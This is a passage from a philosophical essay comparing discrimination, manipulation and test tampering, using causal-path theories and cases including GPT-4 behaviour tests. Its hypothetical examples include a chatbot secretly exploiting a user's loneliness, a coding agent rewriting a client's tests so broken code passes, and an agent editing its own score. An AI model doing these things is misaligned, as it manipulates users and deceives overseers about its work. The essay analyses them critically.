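They also give a behavioural version of the test for systems whose goals we don't know. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice on taking aspirin instead. By this test, it had intended the user to get an ambulance. But the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused to translate them for a user who said they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the first user to make explosives,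 when more probably the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about.

### Changing one feature at a time

We can also compare the three wrongs by taking a clear case of each and changing one feature. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because she is Black, a chatbot secretly exploits a user's loneliness to keep him subscribed, and a coding agent rewrites a client's tests so that broken code passes.

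| What changes | Discrimination | Manipulation | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The affected person agrees in advance** | usually still wrong | often no longer wrong | no longer wrongs the client |
| **The influence is disclosed** | still wrong, perhaps more demeaning | sometimes no longer wrong | client no longer deceived |
| **Nobody intends it** | can still be wrong | disputed | may be only an accident |
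| **Everyone gets the same treatment** | usually no longer discrimination | still wrong | still wrong |
| **Nobody is harmed** | still wrong on most accounts | usually still objectionable | wrong only if it breaches a duty to someone |

Consent does less to make discrimination permissible, partly because discrimination also affects people other than the applicant. If she accepts an offer that is lower because she is Black, she may have had no better one, and her acceptance may help keep other Black workers' pay low. On Moreau's account, she can't consent to a lower social position for the whole group. The lonely user can consent for himself, provided he understands what he is agreeing to.

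Disclosure matters most when secrecy was the problem. A sign saying "No Black applicants" conceals nothing, and Hellman's account can explain why it may be worse than a polite excuse. A chatbot that admits to playing on a user's loneliness may lose its influence over him, but guilt trips work even when they are obvious. A coding agent that reports having changed the tests lets the client discount the result, but it has still disobeyed.

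It is unclear whether manipulation has to be intentional. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone by wanting them to do something and being reckless about how to bring it about. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but Manne thinks she is still manipulating them. If Baron and Manne are right, people can manipulate others without intending to, just as unconscious bias can be enough for discrimination.

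Discrimination differs most clearly from the other two in that it means treating someone worse than someone else. An employer who rejects applicants at random may be foolish, but he isn't discriminating by race. The better-treated person can be imaginary. If an employer with only female staff fires one of them for being a woman, he discriminates because he would have kept a man. Manipulation is no less wrong when it's done to everyone equally, but singling people out can add the wrong of discrimination, as when a chatbot manipulates only users of one religion.

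A defender of the single-wrong view can say that these differences prove little, because wrongs of one kind can differ in detail. Consent makes a boxing match permissible but not a killing, yet punches and killings are both wrong, when they are wrong, as attacks on a person's body. This is a fair reply, but the shared explanation there helps us see why consent to death is more serious than consent to a bruise. "Influence along a forbidden path" doesn't help us predict anything in the table, because we would have to know separately why each path is forbidden.

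### Wrongs without the path, and paths without the wrong

Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same printed test and refuses to provide it in Braille for a blind applicant. The problem is that he doesn't take her blindness into account at all. US law generally requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and few would say that identical treatment is fair here.

The natural remedy for a blind applicant rejected over a test she couldn't read is to give her a Braille version *because* she is blind, which adds a causal path from her disability to the employer's conduct. A defender of the forbidden-path theory could point to the path that already runs from her blindness, through the unreadable test, to her rejection. But her complaint is that the employer failed to respond to her blindness when he should have, much as the car salesman in an earlier example failed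 to respond to whether the car was any good. The theory therefore also needs an account of which paths are required.

Influence can also take a suspect path without wronging anyone, as when a smoker asks for hypnosis. A footballer who feints to the left creates a false belief in a defender and exploits it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts trickery in games among the kinds of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. An agent doesn't wrong its developers by exploiting a bug in a test if they have invited it to exploit any it finds.

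Affirmative action is harder because people disagree about whether it is wrong. Suppose a university gives some preference to Black applicants to offset past exclusion. Race then influences admission directly:

- race → admission

If that path is always forbidden, the university wrongs the white applicants it turns away. Some philosophers agree that it at least discriminates against them, since they think people can discriminate against members of advantaged groups. Others reserve the word "discrimination" for treatment that disadvantages groups that are already badly off. The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina settled only the legal question.

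The explanations of why discrimination is wrong raise questions about the policy that people can disagree on even if they draw the same causal diagram. A harm theorist would ask whether the policy helps people who are badly off. Eidelson would ask whether the university gives the white applicants' interests their proper weight. Hellman would ask whether the policy demeans those applicants, which is doubtful given the history.

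### Refining the labels

A defender can answer all these cases by describing the forbidden paths more carefully. The ban on manipulation could cover only influence that the person hasn't invited. The ban on discrimination could exempt policies that reduce an unjust disadvantage, and the ban on tampering could exempt whatever the designers permit. The defender could also add a requirement to accommodate disabilities. These changes are legitimate, since most moral rules need exceptions, and the refined bans might give the right verdict in every case.

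However, the path then explains less of why each act is wrong. We have to settle whether a smoker invited the hypnotist, whether a disadvantage is unjust and what the designers permitted before we can label the path. We could add variables for some of these facts to the graph, such as one for consent, but we still couldn't learn from the graph why consent excuses the hypnotist and not the employer who pays Black workers less.

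Critics of the doctrine of double effect make a similar complaint. They say that once we spell out the principles that justify causing a particular harm, we don't need the doctrine to explain why causing it is permissible. A surgeon can risk a patient's life because the operation offers the best chance of saving it and the patient has agreed. Calling the patient's death an unintended side effect adds little to that explanation.

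The defender could keep the explanation by giving one reason why all the paths are forbidden, such as respect for persons. That reason would cover much discrimination and manipulation, and tampering that deceives a client, but not the agent that edits its own score in a researchers' game. It would also make disrespect the shared wrong, and people can show disrespect without influencing anyone along a forbidden path. The employer does this when he gives a blind applicant the same printed test as everyone else.
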